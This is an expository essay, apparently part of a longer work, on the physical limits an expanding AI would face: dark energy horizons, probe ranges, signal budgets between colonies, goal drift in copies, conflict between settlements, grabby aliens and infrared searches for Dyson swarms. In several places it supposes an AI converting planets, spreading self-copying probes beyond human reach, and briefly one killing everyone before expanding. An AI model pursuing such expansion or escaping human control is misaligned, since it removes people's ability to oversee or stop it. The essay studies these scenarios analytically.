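Even a probe with perfect brakes and parts that never wore out could not reach most of the galaxies that telescopes can see, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Astronomers attribute this acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and makes up about 70 percent of the universe's energy. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together as the Local Group, so the expansion doesn't separate them, but the distances between this group and other groups keep growing.

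### Why some light never arrives

In an old puzzle, an ant crawls along a rubber rope while someone stretches it. If the rope lengthens by the same amount every minute, even a very slow ant eventually reaches the far end, because the stretching also carries it forward. If the rope doubles in length every minute, a slow ant never gets there. In the standard theory, dark energy stays constant and the universe expands more and more like the second rope.

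Cosmologists describe the stretching with the scale factor *a*(*t*), which is the size of the gap between two distant galaxies at time *t* divided by its size today. In a short time d*t*, light travels a distance *c* d*t*. Dividing this by *a*(*t*) converts it to comoving distance, as measured today. The farthest that light leaving now can ever get is

*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), added up from today to the infinite future.

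Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts *R* at about 16.6 billion light-years. Ord's figure of 16.5 billion comes from the same formula with a slightly different value for today's expansion rate.

Light sent out today can cover only a finite comoving distance, because it covers less each time the gaps between galaxies double. With Ord's values, the first doubling takes 11 billion years, and light covers 7.9 billion light-years of comoving distance in that time. It covers 4.3 billion during the second doubling and 2.2 billion during the third. Each later doubling takes about 12 billion years and adds half as much distance as the one before, so the total approaches a limit of 16.5 billion light-years.

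This limit is farther away than the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, which is now 14.4 billion light-years, though people often confuse the two. Light can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light because the distance at which recession matches light speed is growing. It will level off at 17.3 billion light-years. Light heading for a galaxy slightly more than 14.4 billion light-years away gets farther from it at first, but starts to get closer once this growing boundary around the galaxy overtakes the light.

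### Visible but out of reach

Astronomers can see a galaxy by light that left it long ago, but a probe sent there would also have to cross the space that the expansion of the universe adds during the journey. Ord distinguishes four regions centred on Earth.

| Region | Radius in billions of light-years (comoving) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe | 16.5 | Everything that a signal leaving now could ever reach |
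| Observable universe | 46.4 | Everything whose light or other signals could have reached Earth by now |
| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | Everything that could ever become visible from Earth |
| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | Everything that travellers from Earth could ever see from somewhere |

The first two radii add up to the third. A ray of light that set out at the Big Bang and passes Earth today has covered 46.4 billion light-years and has 16.5 billion still to go. The fourth radius is larger still because a traveller near the edge of the affectable universe could see farther out from there.

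Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe has about 4.5 percent of the volume of the observable one. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion of the 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe. The rest are already out of reach, including every galaxy with a redshift above 1.8, meaning that expansion has stretched its light to more than 2.8 times the original wavelength.

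Many of these lost galaxies will remain visible through telescopes for a very long time. Loeb (2008), in *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy*, calculates that galaxies at redshifts of 5 to 10 will never appear older than about 4 to 6 billion years. Their images will slow, redden and fade as they approach that age, and nothing that happens in them afterwards will be visible from here.

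### How far a probe can get

If a probe could hold a constant fraction of the speed of light, it would travel that fraction of the farthest distance light can reach, or 8.3 billion light-years at 0.5c. But a coasting probe slows relative to the galaxies it passes, because they are receding in the same direction. Its momentum falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor, so it halves when the gaps between galaxies double. That would take about 11 billion years, by which time a probe launched at 0.5c would be passing nearby galaxies at only about 0.28c.

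| Launch speed | Farthest reach if the probe coasts | Farthest reach if relaunches hold the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.0 billion light-years | 8.3 billion light-years |
| 0.8c | 7.6 billion light-years | 13.3 billion light-years |
| 0.99c | 13.3 billion light-years | 16.4 billion light-years |

The coasting figures come from Armstrong and Sandberg, who used older values for the expansion. With Ord's values, the probe launched at 0.5c would reach about 4.3 billion light-years. One sentence in Armstrong and Sandberg's paper gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but their table shows that the unit should be gigaparsecs, which are a thousand times longer.

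Relaunching would not keep the probes' speed perfectly constant, but those in Sandberg's example, which stop every billion years, would cover about nine-tenths of the distance in the last column. Olson treats the outer edge of an expanding civilisation as moving at a constant speed, because simulations of hops from galaxy to galaxy produce very nearly that result. However, every stop needs a new launch site, and the expansion depends on each colony choosing to continue it.

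Slow objects can travel only a tiny distance on this scale. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates a "horizon of intergalactic travel" for objects such as stars that have escaped their galaxies. With Ord's values, a star drifting between galaxies at 1,000 kilometres a second would never travel more than about 27 million light-years, roughly half the distance to the Virgo cluster. Escaping the Milky Way from Earth's position requires about 0.2 percent of light speed, three times the Parker Solar Probe's record.

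Heyl calculates in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* that people in a rocket that kept accelerating could nearly reach the most distant accessible galaxies in about 100 years of their own time, because clocks on such a fast ship run slowly. Billions of years would pass at home. If the crew wanted to come back, the farthest galaxy they could visit would be at a redshift of 0.65, instead of 1.7 for a one-way trip.

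Published counts of reachable galaxies differ even more than the distances do. For probes launched at 0.5c, Armstrong and Sandberg count 116 million galaxies, while Ord's estimate implies about 2.5 billion for probes that hold that speed. Most of the gap arises because probes that hold their speed travel farther, and doubling the distance multiplies the volume by eight. The rest comes mainly from the definition of a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, while Ord uses a survey-based estimate with more than twice as many in the same volume.

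Galaxy counts also depend on the date they describe. Ord's figure of 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe counts those that exist today, whereas the often-quoted figure of two trillion counts distant galaxies as they appear in old light, before many of them merged. Comparing volumes is probably a better way to estimate how much material a probe could reach, because faint galaxies add far more to the number of galaxies than to their total mass.

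### The price of a late start

The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one light-year each year, so its volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion. That puts three to four more galaxies out of reach each year. If an AI took 36 years to build a swarm from Mercury, more than 100 galaxies would become unreachable before it finished.

Those losses are enormous in absolute terms but tiny relative to what remains. Ord calculates that a delay of 50 million years would shrink the reachable volume by about 1 percent, a billion years by about 20 percent, and 10 billion years by about 80 percent. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable. The percentages are nearly the same for slower travel, as long as the probes maintain at least 2 percent of light speed.

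Waiting for better engines therefore only slightly reduces the number of galaxies that probes can reach, whatever the moral value of the galaxies lost. If a chain of probes could sustain 0.51c instead of 0.5c, the extra speed would make up for a delay of more than 300 million years.

A signal sent at the Big Bang could have reached 62.9 billion light-years, but the region within reach today has only about 2 percent of the volume within that distance. Light leaving now would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies that are still accessible and 100 billion years to reach 99 percent of them.

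### Faster than light

These limits would no longer hold if something could travel faster than light. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil hoped that a future superintelligence might find a way around the speed limit, and suggested wormholes, hypothetical tunnels that join distant parts of space. The equations of general relativity allow such tunnels. But in 1988 the physicists Michael Morris and Kip Thorne showed that a tunnel would stay open for travellers only if it contained matter whose energy at least some observers would measure as negative. The only known sources of negative energy produce minute amounts, such as between two metal plates that almost touch.

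Warp drives have the same problem. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble that contracts space in front of a ship and expands it behind. The bubble could travel faster than light, although the ship inside would never overtake a ray of light beside it. Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford calculated in 1997 that a bubble big enough for a ship would need more negative energy than all the ordinary energy in the visible universe. Later designs reduced the amount to roughly the mass of a few stars, but they still needed negative energy, which nobody knows how to collect.

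Even a working wormhole might not enlarge the affectable universe. An ordinary probe would have to carry the far end of the wormhole to its destination, so the wormhole could open only in places the probe could reach anyway, though it would make later trips quicker. A ship inside a faster-than-light warp bubble can't send a signal to the bubble's front wall, so it can't create or steer the bubble. Someone travelling slower than light might have to lay out the negative energy the bubble needs along the route beforehand.

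Relativity also implies that people who could send signals faster than light in any direction could get a message to their own past. Many physicists take this as a sign that faster-than-light signals are impossible. A superintelligence might discover physics that nobody suspects, but that possibility is a much weaker basis for a forecast than the case for a Dyson swarm, which needs no new laws of nature.

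### Is dark energy weakening?

The better-supported doubt about the 16.5-billion-light-year limit concerns dark energy. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) calls the evidence that expansion has sped up "iron-clad" within the usual framework of cosmology. But the limit also depends on the density of dark energy staying constant for tens of billions of years, as it does in ΛCDM, the standard theory.

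Since 2024, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has produced evidence that dark energy is changing. DESI maps galaxies at different distances, which lets astronomers reconstruct how fast space expanded at different times. In 2025 its data, combined with observations of exploding stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang, favoured changing dark energy by 4.2 sigma, short of the 5 sigma physicists usually require before they claim a discovery.

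The evidence that dark energy is changing has since weakened. Lahav and Shah (2026) report in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that better analysis of the exploding stars reduced the preference for changing dark energy to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. In August 2026, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) added a precise measurement from hydrogen gas as it was when the universe was about 3 billion years old. The measurement fits constant dark energy well and is about 2 sigma from the prediction for changing dark energy. Data from DESI and the Big Bang's afterglow together now favour changing dark energy by 2.7 sigma, or 3.2 sigma with exploding stars included.

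Lahav and Shah translate 3.2 sigma into odds of about five to one that dark energy is changing, but call the case "Not Proven", partly because constant dark energy is the simpler theory. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports more confidence from the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey also don't quite fit the standard theory. Five to one seems reasonable for now, though the odds would change quickly if someone found an error in one of the data sets.

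If dark energy does fade away, the limit on light disappears. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) points out that a horizon of this kind exists only in an accelerating universe. Lahav and Shah give an example, based on recent fits to the data, in which expansion goes on forever but its rate starts falling towards zero again in about 6 billion years. The integral for *R* is then infinite. By a rough calculation from their figures, light leaving today would pass the present limit after about 32 billion years and reach the edge of today's observable universe after about 170 billion.

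A coasting probe would still have a limited range, because even slowing expansion reduces its speed relative to the galaxies around it. In the same example, a probe launched at 0.5c could eventually travel about 20 billion light-years, five times as far as with constant dark energy. Only light, or probes that kept relaunching, could go on indefinitely. Even they might arrive too late to find anything useful, because, as Ord notes, most matter may have decayed by the time travellers reached the farthest places.

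The limit on how far we could travel depends on how much dark energy changes, as well as the direction of the change. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. If dark energy is constant, *w* is exactly −1. Heyl finds that the farthest reachable galaxy gets more distant as *w* rises, and that the limit vanishes only if *w* is at least −1/3. If dark energy weakened for a while and then levelled off, there would therefore still be a limit, but it would be farther away. If *w* stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart even atoms.

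The formula that astronomers fit to the data can't show which of these will happen. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) points out that extending it into the future sends *w* towards large positive values. The authors regard this as odd and look for physical models that avoid it. The formula is a convenient summary of the past, so the 170-billion-year figure is only an illustration. Lahav and Shah also consider universes that stop expanding and collapse, which would give travellers a deadline, but find that the data don't favour such universes.

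Exame's *Cientistas encontram possível falha em teoria que explica o universo* (2026) reports that further DESI results are expected in 2027. Lahav and Shah think that three years of observations of exploding stars by the new Rubin Observatory would probably be enough for a 5-sigma detection, if the best estimates don't change. An AI would not need the answer before launching its first probes, because over the next 10 billion years light would cover about 7.4 billion light-years with constant dark energy and 7.5 billion in Lahav and Shah's example.

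## Could an AI spread over light-years act as one?

A computer the size of a planet would spend much of its time waiting for signals to travel between its parts. Sandberg compares designs for these "Jupiter brains" by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the machine by the time one processing step takes. The ratio is about 1 for a human brain, because a nerve signal crosses ten centimetres in roughly the time a nerve cell takes to fire. It is 40 billion for a diamond computer somewhat wider than the Earth, with switches that flip every trillionth of a second, and more than 600 trillion for a Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun.

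The faster a mind's processors run, the longer its own signals seem to take. Light needs about 17 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as Earth's orbit. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, this would feel like about 32 years, and a reply would take another 32.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* compares such delays with human history. When messengers took months to cross a continent, people invented new words and beliefs faster than they could spread them, and languages split into dialects. If a mind on Earth ran a million times faster than a human's, a message to the other side of the planet would seem to it to take a few days. The essay likens this to the delays in the Roman Empire. The Romans governed with such delays for centuries, but a swarm whose messages seemed to take decades would be much harder to keep together.

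An AI could shorten the apparent delay by thinking more slowly, as a reader of the essay pointed out. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across before delays began to slow it down. A mind as wide as the Milky Way, slowed in proportion to its size, would need a million years for each second of human-like thought, so it would complete less than three hours of such thought in 10 billion years.

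Sandberg also suggests building the mind in layers, as in the human brain. Fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in when needed. People still feel that they consciously control actions that the lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. A swarm might likewise experience itself as one mind while its parts did nearly all the work locally. In a galaxy, however, the top layer could intervene so rarely that it would be more like a constitution than a train of thought. The parts could still act as one if they kept the same goals despite very little contact.

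### A limited number of messages

Galaxies within the Local Group can exchange messages for as long as anyone is there to send them. Beyond the group, the expansion of space limits how many messages two galaxies can ever exchange. Olson calculates the number by subtracting the distance each message travels from *R*, the farthest distance that light leaving today can reach.

Suppose a probe travels to a galaxy at distance *d* at an average speed *v*, given as a fraction of *c*. Light could have covered *d*/*v* in the same time, so the journey uses up that much of the budget. Each message between the new colony and home then uses up *d*. The budget runs out after exactly *n* messages if

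*d*/*v* + *nd* = *R*.

Solving for the distance, now called *R*<sub>n</sub>, gives

*R*<sub>n</sub> = *vR*/(1 + *vn*).

If *n* is 0, this is simply *vR*, the farthest the probes will ever get. *R*<sub>1</sub> is the distance of the farthest colony that can report its arrival, and *R*<sub>2</sub> that of the farthest one that can also receive an answer. The share of the final volume that lies within *R*<sub>n</sub> is 1/(1 + *vn*)<sup>3</sup>. Olson uses 16.6 billion light-years for *R*, which gives these results:

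| Expansion speed | Farthest colony (billion light-years) | Farthest colony that can signal home (billion light-years) | Share of volume that can signal home | Share that can also get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26c | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5c | 8.3 | 5.5 | 30% | 13% |
| 0.8c | 13.3 | 7.4 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.99c | 16.4 | 8.3 | 13% | 4% |

If an AI expands faster than about 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it eventually settles can never reach home. That share approaches seven-eighths as the expansion speed approaches the speed of light. Olson compares settling those places to colonising the inside of a black hole, since nobody at home could ever see it happen.

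The AI at home could still send orders to some colonies that could never report back. For example, light that leaves home 10 billion years from now would reach such a colony in a galaxy 9 billion light-years away.

Nearer galaxies can exchange far more messages. Olson finds that NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group at about 6 million light-years, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way. The nearest separate group of galaxies, at 11 million light-years, could exchange about 1,510, and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million, only about 70. Olson counts turns in a conversation, so each message could be any length. But even now, a question to NGC 300 and its answer would take 12 million years. Olson also assumes that dark energy stays constant, and the numbers would be higher if it weakened.

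This limit matters most to an AI with purely local aims. Bostrom argued that such an AI would still harvest distant matter to improve or defend its home planet. Olson points out that this has no benefit beyond *R*<sub>1</sub>, because nothing a colony does there can affect home. The colony couldn't send back the result of a calculation or help stop an attack. If probes travelled at nearly the speed of light, seven-eighths of the volume they could reach would be useless to this AI.

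The AI would therefore want its expansion to stop at *R*<sub>1</sub>, but it would have to rely on copies that had been away for billions of years. Olson notes that if each colony settled the next galaxy for its own reasons, the expansion would continue even if those reasons changed along the way. Stopping requires much closer agreement among the colonies than continuing does.

### Keeping the copies alike

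An AI can protect its goals from random copying errors by storing several copies of them and comparing the copies. Suppose it keeps seven copies of a 100-terabyte file that describes its goals and design, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on any day. Every day it compares the copies and restores each bit by majority vote, so it loses a bit only if that bit flips in at least four copies on the same day. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing any bit of the file over a billion years is about one in 100 million. A commenter in the discussion of *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* also expects that good enough error-correcting codes would probably prevent any errors before the end of the universe.

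Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI could preserve detailed goals perfectly and run institutions that competently pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Preserving the goals is easier than keeping their interpretation the same. Two identical AIs that learn from different experiences may come to interpret the same goal differently, even if the file that stores it hasn't changed in either one. Today's AI models don't have a separate file for their goals, which are spread through the same network that stores everything else they have learned.

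An engineering proposal, *To evolve or not to evolve*, would avoid this by preventing the machines from learning. It combines error-correcting code with fixed neural networks and a ban on transmissions between replicators. It would also make the machines depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth, so that people could stop them by withholding supplies. This might work on the Moon, but a probe in another galaxy could not wait for supplies from Earth, and one that couldn't learn might not cope with a place nobody had visited.

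Goals are also more likely to stay the same over fewer generations of colonies. With the direct launches that Armstrong and Sandberg propose, only two or three generations separate any colony from the original. If each generation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing its goals, the chance of keeping them through three generations would be 99.7 percent. Settlers who crossed the Milky Way in hops of ten light-years would need 10,000 generations, and the chance would fall to about one in 22,000.

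### Selection for speed

Even rare changes could matter if some of them helped colonies spread. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumes that colonies have varied or changeable values and are free to act on them, and that whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. Suppose most colonies build for a thousand years before launching probes, while a few launch after a century. Those few reach the next stars first. Whatever the founders wanted, after enough generations the descendants of the early launchers hold the whole frontier.

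In Hanson's model of such a frontier, each colony launches many probes, but on average only one survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonies could pull ahead by sending faster probes and losing more of them. Colonies would also put a lot of their resources into tougher probes. If one ordinary probe in a trillion survived the trip, halving the risk per light-year would let one in a million survive. Frontier colonies would use only the resources that helped them move on quickly, which Hanson compares to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. An AI that set out to build lasting computers everywhere could end up with descendants that cared mainly about staying in front.

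Selection can't do this if someone controls all the colonies. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors largely untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but agreed that someone would have to work out a model.

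Armstrong and Sandberg reply that selection has little time to work in two or three generations. Pausing between launches also matters less when the hops are longer. At 0.9c, a ten-light-year hop takes 11 years, so a colony that pauses for a century before each launch spreads at about a tenth of the speed of one that doesn't pause. A hop of 10 million light-years takes 11 million years, so the same pause hardly matters. By the edge of the reachable universe, the colonies that never paused would be only about 130,000 light-years ahead, little more than the width of the Milky Way.

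Hanson's wildfire scenario is therefore plausible for settlers who move from star to star, but much less so for long flights between galaxies. A fleet that copied itself on the way, as *Relativistic Colonization* proposes, would again go through the many generations that selection needs. An AI that wanted to stay united would have a reason to avoid copying itself in flight, even if that were faster.

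### Attack and defence

If distant copies came to disagree, the AI at home could do very little about it. It wouldn't learn of a change in a colony a million light-years away until a million years later, and any force it sent would take at least another million years to arrive. The police probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would already have to be in place and make their own decisions. The AI would then depend on the probes keeping their original goals.

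Researchers disagree about who would win a war between settlements. Sandberg favours the defenders, because they could destroy their own resources before an invader took them. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that attackers would always win once both sides had reached the limits of technology. Stone notes that countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone also acknowledges that most people consulted on the question disagreed, and invites readers to supply a counterargument.

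Sandberg mainly considers conquest, while Stone mainly considers destruction, which is easier. A 15-tonne probe at 0.8c carries as much energy as about 200,000 one-megaton bombs. If an attacker launched one at 0.99c from ten light-years away, the light from the launch would arrive only 37 days before the probe, and a planet couldn't move out of the way. A Dyson swarm would be a much harder target, because its owner could move the collectors and lose many of them without losing the rest. Conquering the swarm would be harder still, since a newly arrived replicator would have to start building next to an enemy that already controlled a star's energy output.

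### More settlements, more accidents

Stone's larger argument is about weapons or accidents that could spread through a whole galaxy. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in which empty space falls into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Other examples are strange matter, a hypothetical dense substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact, and self-replicating probes programmed to destroy civilisations. Stone's best guesses are a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is possible and a 20 percent chance that this kind of strange matter is.

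If someone can trigger such a disaster, every independent settlement is another place where it could start. Suppose a galaxy has 100 million settled star systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of setting one off. The galaxy then faces a risk of about 10 percent per century, and after 5,000 years the chance that it has avoided one is below 1 percent. Someone might also trigger one deliberately, and Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale.

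Spreading out is still a good defence against local disasters. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that an AI has some chance of surviving forever if the number of its independent copies grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of failing in any century, and the survivors replace the lost ones afterwards. If the AI starts with two copies and adds two more whenever its age in centuries grows tenfold, it has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but vacuum decay could destroy them all.

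A commenter on Stone's essay argued that people would almost certainly build a superintelligence before they settled other stars, and that it could control every colony and prevent anyone from causing such a disaster. Stone thinks the first interstellar mission could come sooner, but accepts that later, faster ships could probably catch up with it. Stone proposes a similar solution, a system of government that spreads at least as fast as the settlers. It would have to know every route to disaster, watch for all of them and have the power to stop anyone, which Stone admits is close to a description of God. Because of signal delays, it would probably need many superintelligences that acted independently but in coordination.

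If those guardians were identical, they would share every flaw, so a single computer virus, or one mistaken belief about which experiments were safe, could make them all fail. Giving them different designs would reduce that risk but make them more likely to disagree and fight one another.

Stone's calculation also leaves out the limit that the expansion of space puts on how far a disaster can spread. Vacuum decay can't outrun light, so if it began in a colony beyond *R*<sub>1</sub>, it could never reach home. If settlement spread at close to light speed, a disaster that began in the outer seven-eighths of the settled volume could never reach the home galaxy. Colonies there would still be in danger from their neighbours.

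## If expansion is possible, why is the sky not full of it?

If an AI from Earth could fill a galaxy with machines, an AI from somewhere else could have done so already. According to Universe Today, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in the 1950s, and Michael Hart turned the question into a formal argument in 1975. The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between how easily life might spread through space and the lack of any sign that it has.

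Other civilisations have had plenty of time to reach us. A fleet moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Milky Way 4,500 times since Earth formed, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology. Beyond the Milky Way, Armstrong and Sandberg count 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached Earth by now. Probes moving at nearly the speed of light would have covered about twice the distance, so they could have come from about eight times as many galaxies.

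Yet Mercury is still intact and sunlight still leaves the solar system freely. Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler concluded from such facts that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues call the argument flawed, because people have barely begun to search for probes or other traces of a visit. That objection is good if a visitor might have left one dormant probe on an asteroid, but it barely applies to matter conversion, because we can see that the planets are still here without a special search.

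The silence puts an upper limit on the number of civilisations that arise, multiplied by the chance that each one expands, but it doesn't show which of the two is small. If 500 civilisations had arisen early enough in those 2.6 million galaxies, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of sending converting probes in every direction, the chance that none did would be less than 1 percent.

### Grabby aliens

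In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that expanding civilisations exist and try to work out where they are. In their model, these "grabby" civilisations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they take, and keep new civilisations like ours from arising there.

The model begins with how long life takes to produce a civilisation. Evolution has to get through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>n</sup>. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

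On planets that succeed, the hard steps are evenly spaced on average, however difficult each one is, and the time left after the last step is about as long as the other gaps. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate *n*, the number of hard steps. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years out of a total of 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared some 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13. They choose six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

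These numbers make humanity look surprisingly early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long, and under the *T*<sup>n</sup> rule advanced life is much more likely to appear on planets with that much time. If planets can stay habitable for a trillion years, then in nearly every version of the calculation less than 1 percent of all advanced life should have appeared by now.

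Grabby aliens would explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. If they are going to fill the universe fairly soon, any civilisation that finds empty space around it must have appeared before they arrived, and most long-lived planets will never have time to produce one. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation, and from this they estimate that such civilisations appear roughly once per million galaxies. They also estimate that grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, that each civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

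Nobody has observed any of this, and the estimates, including the claim that aliens already hold nearly half of space, depend on humanity's early date being a real puzzle. Most long-lived stars are small red dwarfs. If their planets can't support advanced life, humanity is not especially early and there is little for the deadline to explain. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe*, suspects that they can't, and notes that the first searches for air on two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 were not very promising. Hanson and colleagues reply that such doubts assume life must follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of the problems red dwarfs cause. Astronomers don't yet know enough about these planets to settle the question.

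### How much warning would there be?

If grabby aliens held that much space, they should be easy to see. Hanson and colleagues calculate that a visible alien region would typically look much larger than the full Moon. They explain why we see none with Olson's earlier point that a fast expansion arrives soon after its own light, which leaves little time to see it coming.

Suppose an AI begins expanding a billion light-years away. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light reaches Earth after a billion years. Probes moving at 0.5c arrive a billion years after the light, so astronomers have that long to notice them coming. If the probes move at 0.99c, astronomers have only about 10 million years.

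*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives a formula for this. If expansions move at a fraction *v* of light speed, then of those that began early enough for their light to have reached a given place by now, a share *v*³ would have reached it too. Only the remaining 1 − *v*³ would be visible on their way. The last column of the table combines this formula with Hanson and colleagues' estimate to give the chance that someone in the free part of space sees no aliens, if 45 percent of space is taken and expansions begin at random places.

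| Expansion speed | Warning from a billion light-years away | Share visible before arrival | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33c | 2 billion years | 96% | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 88% | 1.5% |
| 0.8c | 250 million years | 49% | 57% |
| 0.9c | 110 million years | 27% | 80% |
| 0.99c | 10 million years | 3% | 98% |

This is why Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens move at more than half the speed of light. But their inference assumes that aliens hold much of space. If there are hardly any aliens, the sky would look empty however fast they moved.

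Olson and Ord expect expansion to be slow, before anyone looks at the sky, because they start from the self-indication assumption. This means reasoning as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who might exist, which favours theories that contain more observers in your position. Slow expansion leaves more empty space in which civilisations like ours can arise, so the assumption multiplies the odds of each speed *v* by 1/*v*³. Someone who thought the highest practical speed was equally likely to be 0.1c or 0.9c would become 99.9 percent confident in 0.1c.

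Slow expansions should be easy to see, so a search that finds nothing pushes the odds back, all the way to 50:50 if it would have found every expansion in view. Even if it could have found only a tenth of them, Olson and Ord's formula reduces the confidence in 0.1c to 88 percent. Olson and Ord don't estimate what fraction present-day astronomers would have noticed. They suggest that Breakthrough Starshot could test their expectation by running into unforeseen difficulties, but the project paused before it flew anything.

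The same rule lowers the estimated chance that a civilisation like ours ever expands, and only starting to expand, not any search, could raise it again. Olson and Ord take this as bad news for human survival, since every independent obstacle to expansion becomes more likely. But the rule makes it less likely that an AI would kill everyone and then spread across the universe, because that would count as an expansion. Olson and Ord also acknowledge reasons to doubt the rule.

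### Searching galaxies for waste heat

A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would be dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. As part of the G-HAT survey, Griffith (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, used NASA's WISE infrared telescope to check about 100,000 galaxies for such swarms. Dust warmed by young stars or by a central black hole also glows in the infrared, so this method could only rule out civilisations that used most of a galaxy's light. No galaxy had a civilisation using more than 85 percent of its light. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that a civilisation could be using over half, including Arp 220, a dusty galaxy in the middle of a merger.

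Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied only 129 galaxies, but much more closely. They compared each galaxy's brightness at 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to infrared, with a model of its stars, dust and central black hole, then tested whether adding swarms improved the match. Swarms would absorb as much energy from starlight as they gave off as heat, which helps distinguish them from ordinary dust.

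To check the method, the researchers added artificial swarm signals to the data. They could detect swarms using as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in old galaxies that form few new stars. In spiral galaxies, the limit was about 20 percent because they contain more warm dust. The light from all the real galaxies could be explained without swarms.

| Search | Galaxies | What it could rule out | Swarms found |
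|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith | about 100,000 | swarms using more than 85% of the starlight | none |
| Lacki (2016) | about 3 million | galaxies completely enclosed by very cold machinery | none |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | swarms using more than 4–20%, depending on the galaxy | none |

A fourth study, *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026), gives limits of 1.7 to 2.9 percent for about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues object that it treats every galaxy as being as bright as the Milky Way and leaves out those where waste heat would be hardest to recognise.

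Curtis and colleagues conclude from their 129 galaxies, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies contain swarms using a quarter of the starlight. This limit is useful if each galaxy is an independent case. It is a much weaker test of the grabby model, because a grabby civilisation would hold at least 100,000 neighbouring galaxies, so a sample of nearby ones would probably be either almost entirely converted or untouched. A better test would compare galaxies in widely separated parts of the sky.

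Cold machinery could also escape notice. Curtis and colleagues' limits apply to swarms warmer than about 100 K, while the sparse swarms Garrett imagines would run at 5 to 28 K. Lacki searched for heat only slightly above the temperature of the microwave background, but that search would have detected only galaxies with every star hidden.

### Ten suspicious stars

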